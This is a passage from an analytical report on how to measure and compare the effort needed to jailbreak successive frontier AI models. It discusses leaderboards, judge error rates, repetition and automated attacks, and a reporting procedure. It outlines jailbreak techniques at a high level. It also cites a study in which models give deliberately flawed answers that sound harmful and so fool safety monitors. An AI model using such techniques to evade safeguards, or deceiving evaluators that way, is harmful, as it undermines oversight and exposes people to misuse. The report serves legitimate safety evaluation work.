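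The leaderboard can't show whether the two stronger developers' models became more resistant from one release to the next. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and none on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each newer model could be far more resistant than its predecessor, or slightly less, and the result would look the same.

The $14,200 limit applies only to random search through FAR.AI's candidates. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, before launch. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, which suggests that hiring an expert could be much cheaper than buying more random attempts. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI tested the released version, after OpenAI had dealt with the reported jailbreaks, and may have used a different standard of success.

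The results for the weaker models support the same conclusion. FAR.AI notes that expert-guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. It also had only half as many candidates, so its success rate per candidate was 12 times as high on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar prices don't include the expertise or the work of building the toolkit.

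### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic had said that extensive internal and external testing showed the model was not easy to jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny used several AI agents to work on the prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

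Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak has to get past the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like developing bioweapons or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only persuaded the model to keep talking after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model. The separate classifiers, which Anthropic relies on for the worst dangers, had not failed. Anthropic also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

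If any compliance with a forbidden request counts as a jailbreak, Pliny may well have succeeded, with at most the short time since launch as the effort needed. Pliny failed by Anthropic's definition, so under that definition the same work gives only a lower limit on the effort needed. No amount of testing before launch could settle the disagreement, because the two sides were measuring the time needed for different results.

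Anthropic's definition is more useful for judging whether the model could help someone cause mass harm, but less useful to a customer worried about harms such as psychological manipulation, which the strongest classifiers may not cover. It also requires someone to judge what counts as meaningful help, and a developer defending its new product is not well placed to do that. Outsiders can't check either side's account from screenshots alone.

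The launch version of Fable 5 had a weakness that was serious even by a strict standard, and that weakness led to US export controls. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so we can't use the leaderboard to judge who was right in June.

The same problem affects the other figures in hours and dollars. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in one subject. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on all of OpenAI's cyber requests. UK AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. However, the published measure in its 40-fold comparison is compliance, which doesn't show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could use it. Testers who stop at a looser standard will usually report less effort.

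### How much one timing can show

UK AISI gives one time for each system in its 40-fold comparison. Searches for jailbreaks depend partly on luck, since an expert may try the right idea first or last. A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, so that search times follow an exponential distribution. If two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the second would take at least $r$ times as long as the first is

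$$P\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\ge r\right)=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If the two systems were equally hard to break, the chance of a ratio at least as large as the observed one, about 42, would be 2.3%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio of average times is about 2 to 800. Five independent searches on each system would narrow this to 14 to 125 if the observed ratio of average times stayed the same.

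The assumptions don't fit the actual test very well, because the expert found a public technique for the first system instead of having to discover one. They still show that "40 times" is much less precise than it sounds. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

The test is hard to repeat. An expert who has already found a jailbreak can't search for it again as if it were unknown, so each new search needs a different person or team. Experts differ in skill, and few can break the strongest systems. If one team tests the old model and another tests the new one, the result partly reflects differences between the teams.

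A team that tests both systems has six more months of experience and more techniques by the second test. Davies says the institute's attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders improve. The team that needed seven hours on the later system might have needed much longer with its earlier skills, so the 40-fold figure could understate the improvement for an attacker whose skill stayed the same. But the public technique for the first system inflates the figure, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

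Real attackers also face obstacles that expert hours may not measure. OpenAI monitors accounts for cyber misuse and can restrict or ban them. If a developer exempts its testers from bans, a jailbreak that takes them six hours could take much longer for an attacker who keeps losing accounts. A successor model with better account monitoring would then be harder to misuse even if testers could still break it in six hours.

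### When programs do the searching

Automation can reduce the expert hours needed to break a model even when the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may spend only a little time setting it up, then let it run the search.

When an attack is automated, a tester comparing two models has to run it on both and report the number of queries as well as the expert's hours. Suppose an expert took seven hours to break an old model by hand, and a year later broke its successor with 30 minutes of setup and a program that sent a large number of queries. By expert hours alone, the successor looks 14 times easier to break. But the same program might have broken the old model after five minutes of setup and a tenth as many queries, which would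 make the successor harder to break.

FAR.AI's prices, by contrast, exclude every attack that learns from the target's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running a separate search for each candidate and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore omits the methods most likely to jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

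A jailbreak's value to an attacker also depends on how long it keeps working. Against a closed model, seven hours of work may be wasted as soon as the developer notices and blocks the technique, and the attacker has to start again. A developer that finds and fixes jailbreaks faster can therefore increase the hours and money needed to maintain access, even if each new jailbreak takes as long to develop as the last. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Struppek and colleagues broke with a public jailbreak, the attacker has to do the work only once.

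## Audits of judges, harmful requests and success rates

Testers stop counting attempts, dollars or hours when a judge decides that an attack has succeeded, so an error by the judge makes the measured effort wrong too.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make those figures comparable. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. For a jailbreak test, this requires requests that really are harmful and a judge that can recognise a success.

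The same judge can be more accurate on one model than on the other, so running an identical test on both models isn't enough to meet the second condition. An identical test isn't always necessary either, since a comparison can be fair even when an adaptive attacker sends each model different prompts.

### One response against 392

The comparison of 31% and 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat fails the first condition, because one attack got a single response per request and the other got 392 (8 under each of 49 settings). The first attack took 500 steps to optimise the string it appends to each request, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives it 392 chances, using strings from its earlier steps.

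They also reran the 49 settings on the same model, with 49 responses per request under each. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting, except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it moved others from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

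Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best method scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries per request, most methods scored below 60%, and the unaltered requests scored 31% with one try each. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. However, the extra tries could account for most of the apparent gain from 31% to 88%.

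### How judge errors change a success rate

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. If a fraction $\alpha$ of responses really succeed, the judge correctly flags $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$ of all responses and wrongly flags $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. With one response per request, the expected score is therefore

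$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured ASR is 0.60 for the first and 0.46 for the second. It follows that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. A developer who replaced the first system with the second could therefore report a 14-point improvement even though the true success rate is the same.

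Testers who know both error rates for each model can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. But the correction requires hand-labeling a sample of each model's responses, including responses that the judge did not flag. It also magnifies other errors. Here the denominator is 0.6, so an error of one percentage point in the ASR becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate.

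In practice the error rates are often large. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two collections of responses. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes in one collection and 3.9% in the other. The judge from JailbreakBench classified 85.5% of the responses in the second collection correctly, but only 65% of those it flagged were real successes. That collection leaves out refusals, so its cases are harder to judge than most.

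Judges given the same instructions can also differ widely. On the second collection, *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, recognised only 26% of the successful jailbreaks. Mu's results for StrongREJECT on the same collection imply at least 74%. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different language models to apply the instructions. A developer who upgrades the model behind the judge should therefore rescore the earlier release's saved responses with the new judge before comparing releases.

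*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for judges, based on human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, judges often did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the responses. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger of two Gemma models.

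The labels cover only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the audit leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The judges would do much better on a full set of responses. But flagged responses are what a success rate counts, and people seem to have rated only about 22% of them harmful. (The paper's percentages say 78%, but its counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses imply the reverse.)

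### When the successor answers differently

A judge's error rates can change between releases because the newer model writes differently. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which trains the model to give as much help as the safety policy allows. A model trained this way may answer part of a request, add cautions or suggest a safer alternative. A judge that mostly looks for refusals could easily count these answers as jailbreaks.

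Suppose the true attack success rate is 30% on the old model and 20% on the new one. The judge detects 95% of successes on both, but it wrongly flags as successes 2% of the old model's blunt refusals and 12% of the new model's redirected answers. The measured rates are then 29.9% and 28.6%, so a one-third reduction in the success rate almost disappears.

The error can also favour the newer model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* manually checked successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that read only the opening would miss the harmful content. Length may matter too, since Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured success rates fall as models write longer responses, although extra text at the end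 shouldn't make a harmful answer harmless.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors that make them harmless. These answers fooled every output-only monitor tested. The tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family, so a successor could have it when its predecessor didn't. A text-based judge would then report more jailbreaks even though the attacker would get less useful help.

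Franco argues that using the same five judges for every model preserves the gaps between models, because any bias shifts all the rates in the same direction. According to the formula, this holds only if the judges' error rates are similar on each model, and Franco's results give some reason for doubt. Requiring all five judges to agree, instead of four, cuts the success rate by three quarters for Opus 4.8 (from 5.76% to 1.37%) but only by half for Fable 5.1 (from 8.19% to 4.11%). The judges evidently agreed more often about Fable 5.1's harmful answers, which could reflect a real difference in how harmful the answers were or a difference in style. Distinguishing the two would require human labels for both models.

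Judges can differ widely, so using a panel reduces the effect of one outlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the responses that the first-stage scorer had flagged, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. But agreement among judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) suggests that the right answer can depend on the user's apparent intent, with limited help for an ambiguous request and refusal or redirection for a malicious one. A judge that only separates compliance from refusal can't assess whether a partial answer was appropriate. The paper also found that models could change their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

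### False positives over many attempts

Judge errors distort results more in a test with many attempts. In the earlier best-of-N example, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless responses made a safe model appear to fail on 63% of requests within 1,000 attempts. At the false positive rates that Mu measured for the best judge, a safe model would appear to fail on half the requests after 12 to 18 attempts, if the errors were independent. The problem would probably be smaller in a real test, because most failed attempts end in plain refusals and a judge tends to repeat its errors on the same kinds of response.

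False positives also shrink the measured effort ratio. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on the old model and a 0.1% chance on the new one, so an attacker needs ten times as many attempts on the new model. With a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 0.1% of failures, the measured chances are about 1.0% and 0.19%, and the measured effort ratio is about 5 instead of 10. False positives make up a larger share of the measured successes when the new model is more resistant.

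*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in best-of-N. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest measured ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. Hughes and colleagues had largely avoided the problem in the original best-of-N study by reading every flagged response. Multiplying by the share is a rough correction, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This requires more target calls, but also makes it possible to estimate when the first real success came.

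### Three ways to score the same attacks

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave an average success rate of 68.3%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 20.0%, and the model Qwen3-30B, applying the StrongREJECT instructions, gave 26.8%.

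The ranking of attacks depended on the procedure used to judge success. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under keyword matching (96.0%) and the classifier (62.7%), but the lowest under the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). The researchers read 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the Qwen3 judge on some attacks. One fictional-scenario attack had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge.

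Changing the budget reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, under the original settings, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional-scenario attack. When both could produce at most five candidate responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

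The overall order of the models did not change. The table gives each model's average over the eight attacks, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

This offers only limited reassurance to people who compare models, because the size of the difference depended heavily on the judge. Vicuna failed about twice as often as Llama 2 under the first two procedures and nearly five times as often under the third. The order also changed for individual attacks. With the rewriting attack, keyword matching counted 50 successes in 50 on Qwen3 8B and 49 on Vicuna, while the Qwen3 judge counted 2 and 32 respectively. Successive releases may well differ less than these three models do, and changing the judge could then more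 easily reverse their order. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against human labels in their setting or repeat the full experiment, so they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

In a further test, they sent Llama 2 7B each unaltered request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the three scoring procedures had found a success. With 100, keyword matching counted 100% of requests as successful, the classifier 80% and the Qwen3 judge 50%. An informal reading of the responses suggested about 42%. Repetition alone therefore produces some successes, but perhaps only half as many as keyword matching counted.

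This also casts doubt on the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues got from repetition, because they used the same classifier. They also sampled at a higher temperature, which tends to produce more incoherent text that a judge can misclassify. The real rate was probably well below 83%.

### Requests that are not harmful

Another weakness of the 160 requests behind that figure is that models often answered them without any attack. The earlier study had written ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, and in some categories, including adult content, unaltered requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. One was for an explanation of how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can give without violating any reasonable reading of the policies.

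They then compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found that one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Many only ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 refused the request that clearly violated the policy. Yet the study that introduced these requests had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category.

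Harmless requests can make a safer successor look worse. Suppose 30% of the requests on a list are harmless. The old model needlessly refuses half of these and the new one answers them all, while the success rate on the harmful requests falls from 20% to 10%. The ASR over the whole list rises from 29% to 37%, even though the new model handles both kinds of request better.

Someone has to check each request against a stated policy before seeing either model's answers. Testers can't instead drop every request that the old model answers directly, because some of those requests may be harmful ones that it should have refused. Dropping them would hide the old model's failures while still counting the new model's. The policy may also change between releases, as OpenAI's usage policy has several times. If the new policy allows a request that the old one prohibited, the new model's answer isn't a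 jailbreak.

Comparisons between subjects are harder still, because nobody has calibrated the requests to be equally difficult. A list might contain the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate exam on hate speech, as Chouldechova and colleagues put it. A model that fails more often on one subject may have faced easier requests there.

### What equal budgets cannot repair

Giving both models 1,000 attempts per request would have prevented the 392-to-1 mistake. It would not correct a judge that misclassifies responses because of the successor's style, and the extra attempts would give that judge more chances to be wrong. It also would not fix a list of harmless requests.

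A successful jailbreak may also be more useful to the attacker on one model than on another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% on the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Opus took twice as many attempts to break, an attacker who needed a correct answer to a difficult question might still do better with Opus.

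## How to report the effort needed to break a model

A developer who announces that a new model is ten times as hard to jailbreak as the old one should also report the effort needed to break each model, with enough detail about the test for outsiders to judge both the effort and the ratio. If breaking the old model took one minute and breaking the new one takes ten, few attackers will give up. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly points out that labs usually compare a model with the version before it, which shows whether the model improved but not whether it is secure.

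### What official bodies recommend

The official guidance closest to this problem is the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for developers. First, they state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and their assumptions. Second, they list the safeguards, including any that keep attackers from getting access at all. Third, they gather evidence, such as red-teaming results and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or check it. Fourth, they plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear. Fifth, they explain why all this is sufficient. The institute suggests sharing the explanation with third parties and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

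These steps suit a developer deciding whether one system is safe enough to release. The developer could follow all five without retesting the previous model.

Effort estimates can directly inform that decision. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al.) describes a hypothetical developer that estimates the effort needed to evade its safeguards, then puts the estimate into a quantitative model of misuse risk. Overestimating the effort would lead the developer to underestimate the risk.

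*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) was published by NAAIMES, a network that includes nine countries and the European Union. It doesn't cover red-teaming or safeguard tests, but its advice on comparing models also applies to jailbreaks. Evaluators should always score different models' outputs in the same way, but they may prompt the models differently to find the most each one can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. For jailbreaks, this means keeping the judge the same and letting the attack differ between models. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test.

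US guidance also mostly covers other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers only automated benchmarks; guidelines for other evaluations are to follow. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty, and both mistakes are easy to make with jailbreak success rates.

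### A procedure for comparing two releases

The following procedure adapts this advice to two releases and adds proposals from researchers.

1. State the threat model before testing. Chouldechova and colleagues define one by what counts as a success, which requests the attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has.
2. Check the harmful requests against a written policy and use the same ones for both models. Set aside a separate group for developing attacks.
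3. Record the exact version of each model, the safeguards switched on and the settings, including the system prompt, temperature and amount of reasoning.
4. Use the same judge for both models, and publish its error rates on each.
5. Give attackers the same starting knowledge, time and target calls to develop attacks on each model.
6. Retest the predecessor with current attacks instead of reusing its old score.
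7. Publish the success rate at every budget up to the limit, separately for each subject and type of attack, along with the number of requests that never broke.
8. Keep a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, without detailed records, it is often impossible to correct a faulty comparison afterwards.

The fifth step is difficult with human attackers because they learn from the first model they attack. One solution is to have two teams attack both models in opposite orders. If the testers also want to know why resistance changed, they can replay the attacks developed against each model on the other, as in the four-cell comparison.

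Testers also need to choose model settings carefully. In the first round of FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 ran at medium reasoning and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at the second-highest level available. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, so the difference put Fable 5 at a disadvantage. This didn't matter because neither model had a universal jailbreak, but it could easily distort a closer comparison. If customers can choose the reasoning level, so can attackers, and testers should let them choose it for both models.

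Effort also doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. It would be useful to report a grade like this alongside the effort figure.

### One setting or all of them

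Most attacks have settings that the attacker can change, such as the number of rounds or the style of persuasion, and researchers often publish only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose adding two figures. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one of the tested settings broke. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average:

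$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if every setting does equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works.

One study tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The first was iterative refinement, with three styles of persuasion and one to three rounds. The second taught the model an invented code and then sent the request in that code, with 36 combinations of settings.

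| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Union coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Refinement, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Invented code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Invented code, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Invented code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

The share of requests broken by at least one setting is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single setting. The choice of setting matters even more when a tester moves from one model to another. The setting that broke 81% of requests on Mistral 7B broke only 1% on Llama 3.1 8B, where the best setting broke 17% and all 36 together broke 43%. A developer who tunes an attack on the predecessor and keeps the same setting for the successor could therefore overestimate the successor's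 resistance.

Some of the 18 to 33 points may simply come from extra tries. With the invented code, the best setting got one response per request and the full set got 36. Maple and colleagues don't report how many requests the best setting would have broken with 36 tries. Their refinement results suggest that variety is not always the best use of target calls. On Mistral 7B, one round with each of the three styles broke 48% of requests, while three rounds with a single style broke 53% to 69%, depending on the style. Both approaches take three target calls, and on Qwen3 0.6B they did about equally well.

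Union coverage is useful for comparing releases if both models get the same settings and number of calls. VSM is less useful because it depends on how many poor settings the tester includes. On all three models, the invented code worked best when it left every letter unchanged and so disguised nothing. If we count only the six settings that leave every letter unchanged, VSM on Mistral 7B falls from 0.80 to 0.19.

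### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer compares Model A with its successor, Model B, on 200 fraud requests and 200 cyber requests. Two teams each spend 40 hours developing attacks on each model, with the same number of calls to each. One team starts with Model A and the other with Model B. The testers then combine the techniques found for each model in an automated attacker, which can make up to 1,000 calls per request. People check every response the judge flags, and the attack continues if they reject the flag.

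The table shows how many of the 200 requests in each subject broke within a given number of calls.

| Target calls per request | Fraud, Model A | Fraud, Model B | Cyber, Model A | Cyber, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| 30 | 96 | 40 | 66 | 40 |
| 100 | 124 | 70 | 84 | 84 |
| 300 | 146 | 104 | 98 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 132 | 110 | 150 |

The simplest summary is the ASR at a stated budget. For fraud, it falls from 35% on Model A to 10% on Model B with 10 calls, and from 80% to 66% with 1,000. Neither pair of figures gives a good idea of the other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the same problem. It gives the chance of a break within one attempt on chemical weapons requests as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If further attempts were independent, the rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76% for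 Astra and from 5.7% to almost 100% for Neon, depending on how the risk is spread over the requests. The published rates therefore don't show which model would do better against a persistent attacker.

The budget needed to reach a chosen ASR is closer to what people mean by effort. Suppose the 100th fraud request to break did so at call 35 on Model A and at call 280 on Model B. Breaking half the requests then takes 35 calls per request on A and 280 on B, an effort ratio of 8. The developer should choose the 50% target before seeing the results, because the ratio depends on the target unless both models follow power laws with the same exponent.

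Model A needs 400 calls to reach 75%, and Model B doesn't reach it before testing stops. Model B's result is censored, so the developer can only say that the ratio is more than 2.5. This lower limit depends on when the testers stopped, so it doesn't mean that Model B's advantage is smaller at 75% than at 50%.

The median number of calls to the first success usually leaves out the requests the attacker never broke. In this example, the median on fraud is 15 for Model A and 85 for Model B, a ratio of less than 6. On cyber, it is 14 for A and 78 for B, so B looks more than five times as hard to break, even though the attacker eventually breaks 40 more requests on B than on A.

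An average over all requests has a different problem if each unbroken request counts as the whole budget, as in *Fair ASR*. One attack in that study broke none of the 200 HarmBench requests on gpt-oss-120b, so its average was 100.0 calls, the study's limit. With a limit of 1,000, the average could have been ten times as high on the same model.

The effort ratio also needs an error range. A common method is to draw 200 requests at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping each request's results on the two models together. The tester recalculates the ratio, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For fraud, this range might be 4.7 to 13. It accounts for chance in the choice of requests and in each individual attack, but not in the discovery of techniques, which can affect every request at once. If one team's attacks gave a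 ratio of 5 and the other's gave 14, the developer should publish both.

For cyber requests, which model is more resistant depends on the attacker's budget. Within 10 calls, the attacker breaks 25% of requests on Model A and 8% on Model B. The rates are equal at 100 calls, and by 1,000 the attacker has broken 55% on A and 75% on B. To check whether this reversal could be due to chance, the tester counts the requests that broke on only one model. Suppose 15 broke only on A and 55 only on B within 1,000 calls. The difference is then 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 28.

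Model B is 14 points better than Model A on fraud and 20 points worse on cyber, but pooling the two subjects would hide this. Within 1,000 calls, the attacker breaks 67.5% of all 400 requests on Model A and 70.5% on Model B, so a reader would conclude that very little had changed.

The developer could publish the following statement:

> In November 2026, two outside teams spent equal time developing attacks on Model A and Model B, each with its standard safeguards. On fraud requests, Model B was harder to jailbreak at every budget tested, up to 1,000 target calls per request. Breaking half of these requests took a budget of 280 calls per request on Model B and 35 on Model A, a ratio of 8 (95% interval 4.7 to 13). On cyber requests, Model B was harder to jailbreak with 10 calls per request (8% broken, compared with 25% on Model A) but easier with 1,000 (75%, compared with 55% on Model A).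 The results apply to these versions and to the attack methods listed in the appendix, which also gives the full counts, settings and judge error rates.

A headline claim that Model B is eight times as hard to jailbreak would be wrong for cyber requests, and a persistent attacker would find Model B easier to jailbreak than Model A.

### When nothing breaks

Against the best-defended systems, testers may find no jailbreak at all. Suppose that each of $n$ independent tries has the same chance $p$ of success. They all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

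$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool they came from is 0.3%. A pool of more than 100 million could contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of missing them all. The red-teamer's 500 candidates can't tighten this limit because they aren't a random sample.

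The limit also assumes that the test recognises every success. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried. Even a million failures of FAR.AI's fixed candidates would not establish any limit on how well adaptive attacks work. FAR.AI's announcement therefore describes the $14,000 limit as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak "in this way".

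The tries in an adaptive search are not independent, so dividing 3 by the number of prompts would give a misleadingly low upper limit on the success rate per prompt. Hours are a better unit. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one was the same in every hour, the 95% lower limit on the average search time is 74 divided by 3, or about 25 hours. Reporting that a jailbreak takes more than 74 hours would be a mistake, because a team that needs 30 hours on average would still find nothing in 74 hours about 8% of the time.

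A lower limit on the effort ratio needs similar care. If a team had broken the predecessor in 10 hours, the observed ratio would be more than 7.4. But under the same assumption, two equally resistant models would produce a ratio that large 12% of the time, so one search on each model is too little evidence that the newer one is more resistant. If only the predecessor stays unbroken, the test gives an upper limit on the ratio, and if neither model breaks, it gives neither limit.

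### Cost, disclosure and stale numbers

The obvious objection is that this procedure takes too much work. The worked comparison requires 160 hours of team time and up to 800,000 target calls, not counting the calls used to develop the attacks. The testers could instead make 100 calls per request and continue to 1,000 only for a random quarter of the requests. This would cut the maximum to 260,000 calls, but raise the margin of error on the 20-point cyber difference from about 8 points to 15. NAAIMES leaves open whether less demanding versions of an evaluation count as good practice. They seem reasonable if developers limit their claims to match, so that a developer who stops at 100 calls per request makes no claim about resistance at 1,000.

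Some of this reporting takes almost no extra work. Maple and colleagues point out that researchers have often already run several settings to choose one, and only need to publish the other results. They don't ask anyone to test every possible setting, or to stop reporting the best one.

Testers can publish counts and budget curves without publishing the attacks, which reduces the risk that detailed results will help attackers. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and gave unredacted transcripts only to the affected developers. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, which also keeps them out of training data. Outsiders can't reproduce the results without the attacks, so the developer should let at least one independent evaluator rerun them.

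Even a bare number can help an attacker. When FAR.AI published a price of $58 for breaking Grok 4.5, it showed attackers which model to try first. FAR.AI notes that people could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching, so keeping the price secret would probably have given little protection. It still makes sense to give a developer time to fix a serious weakness before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix one once they know about it.

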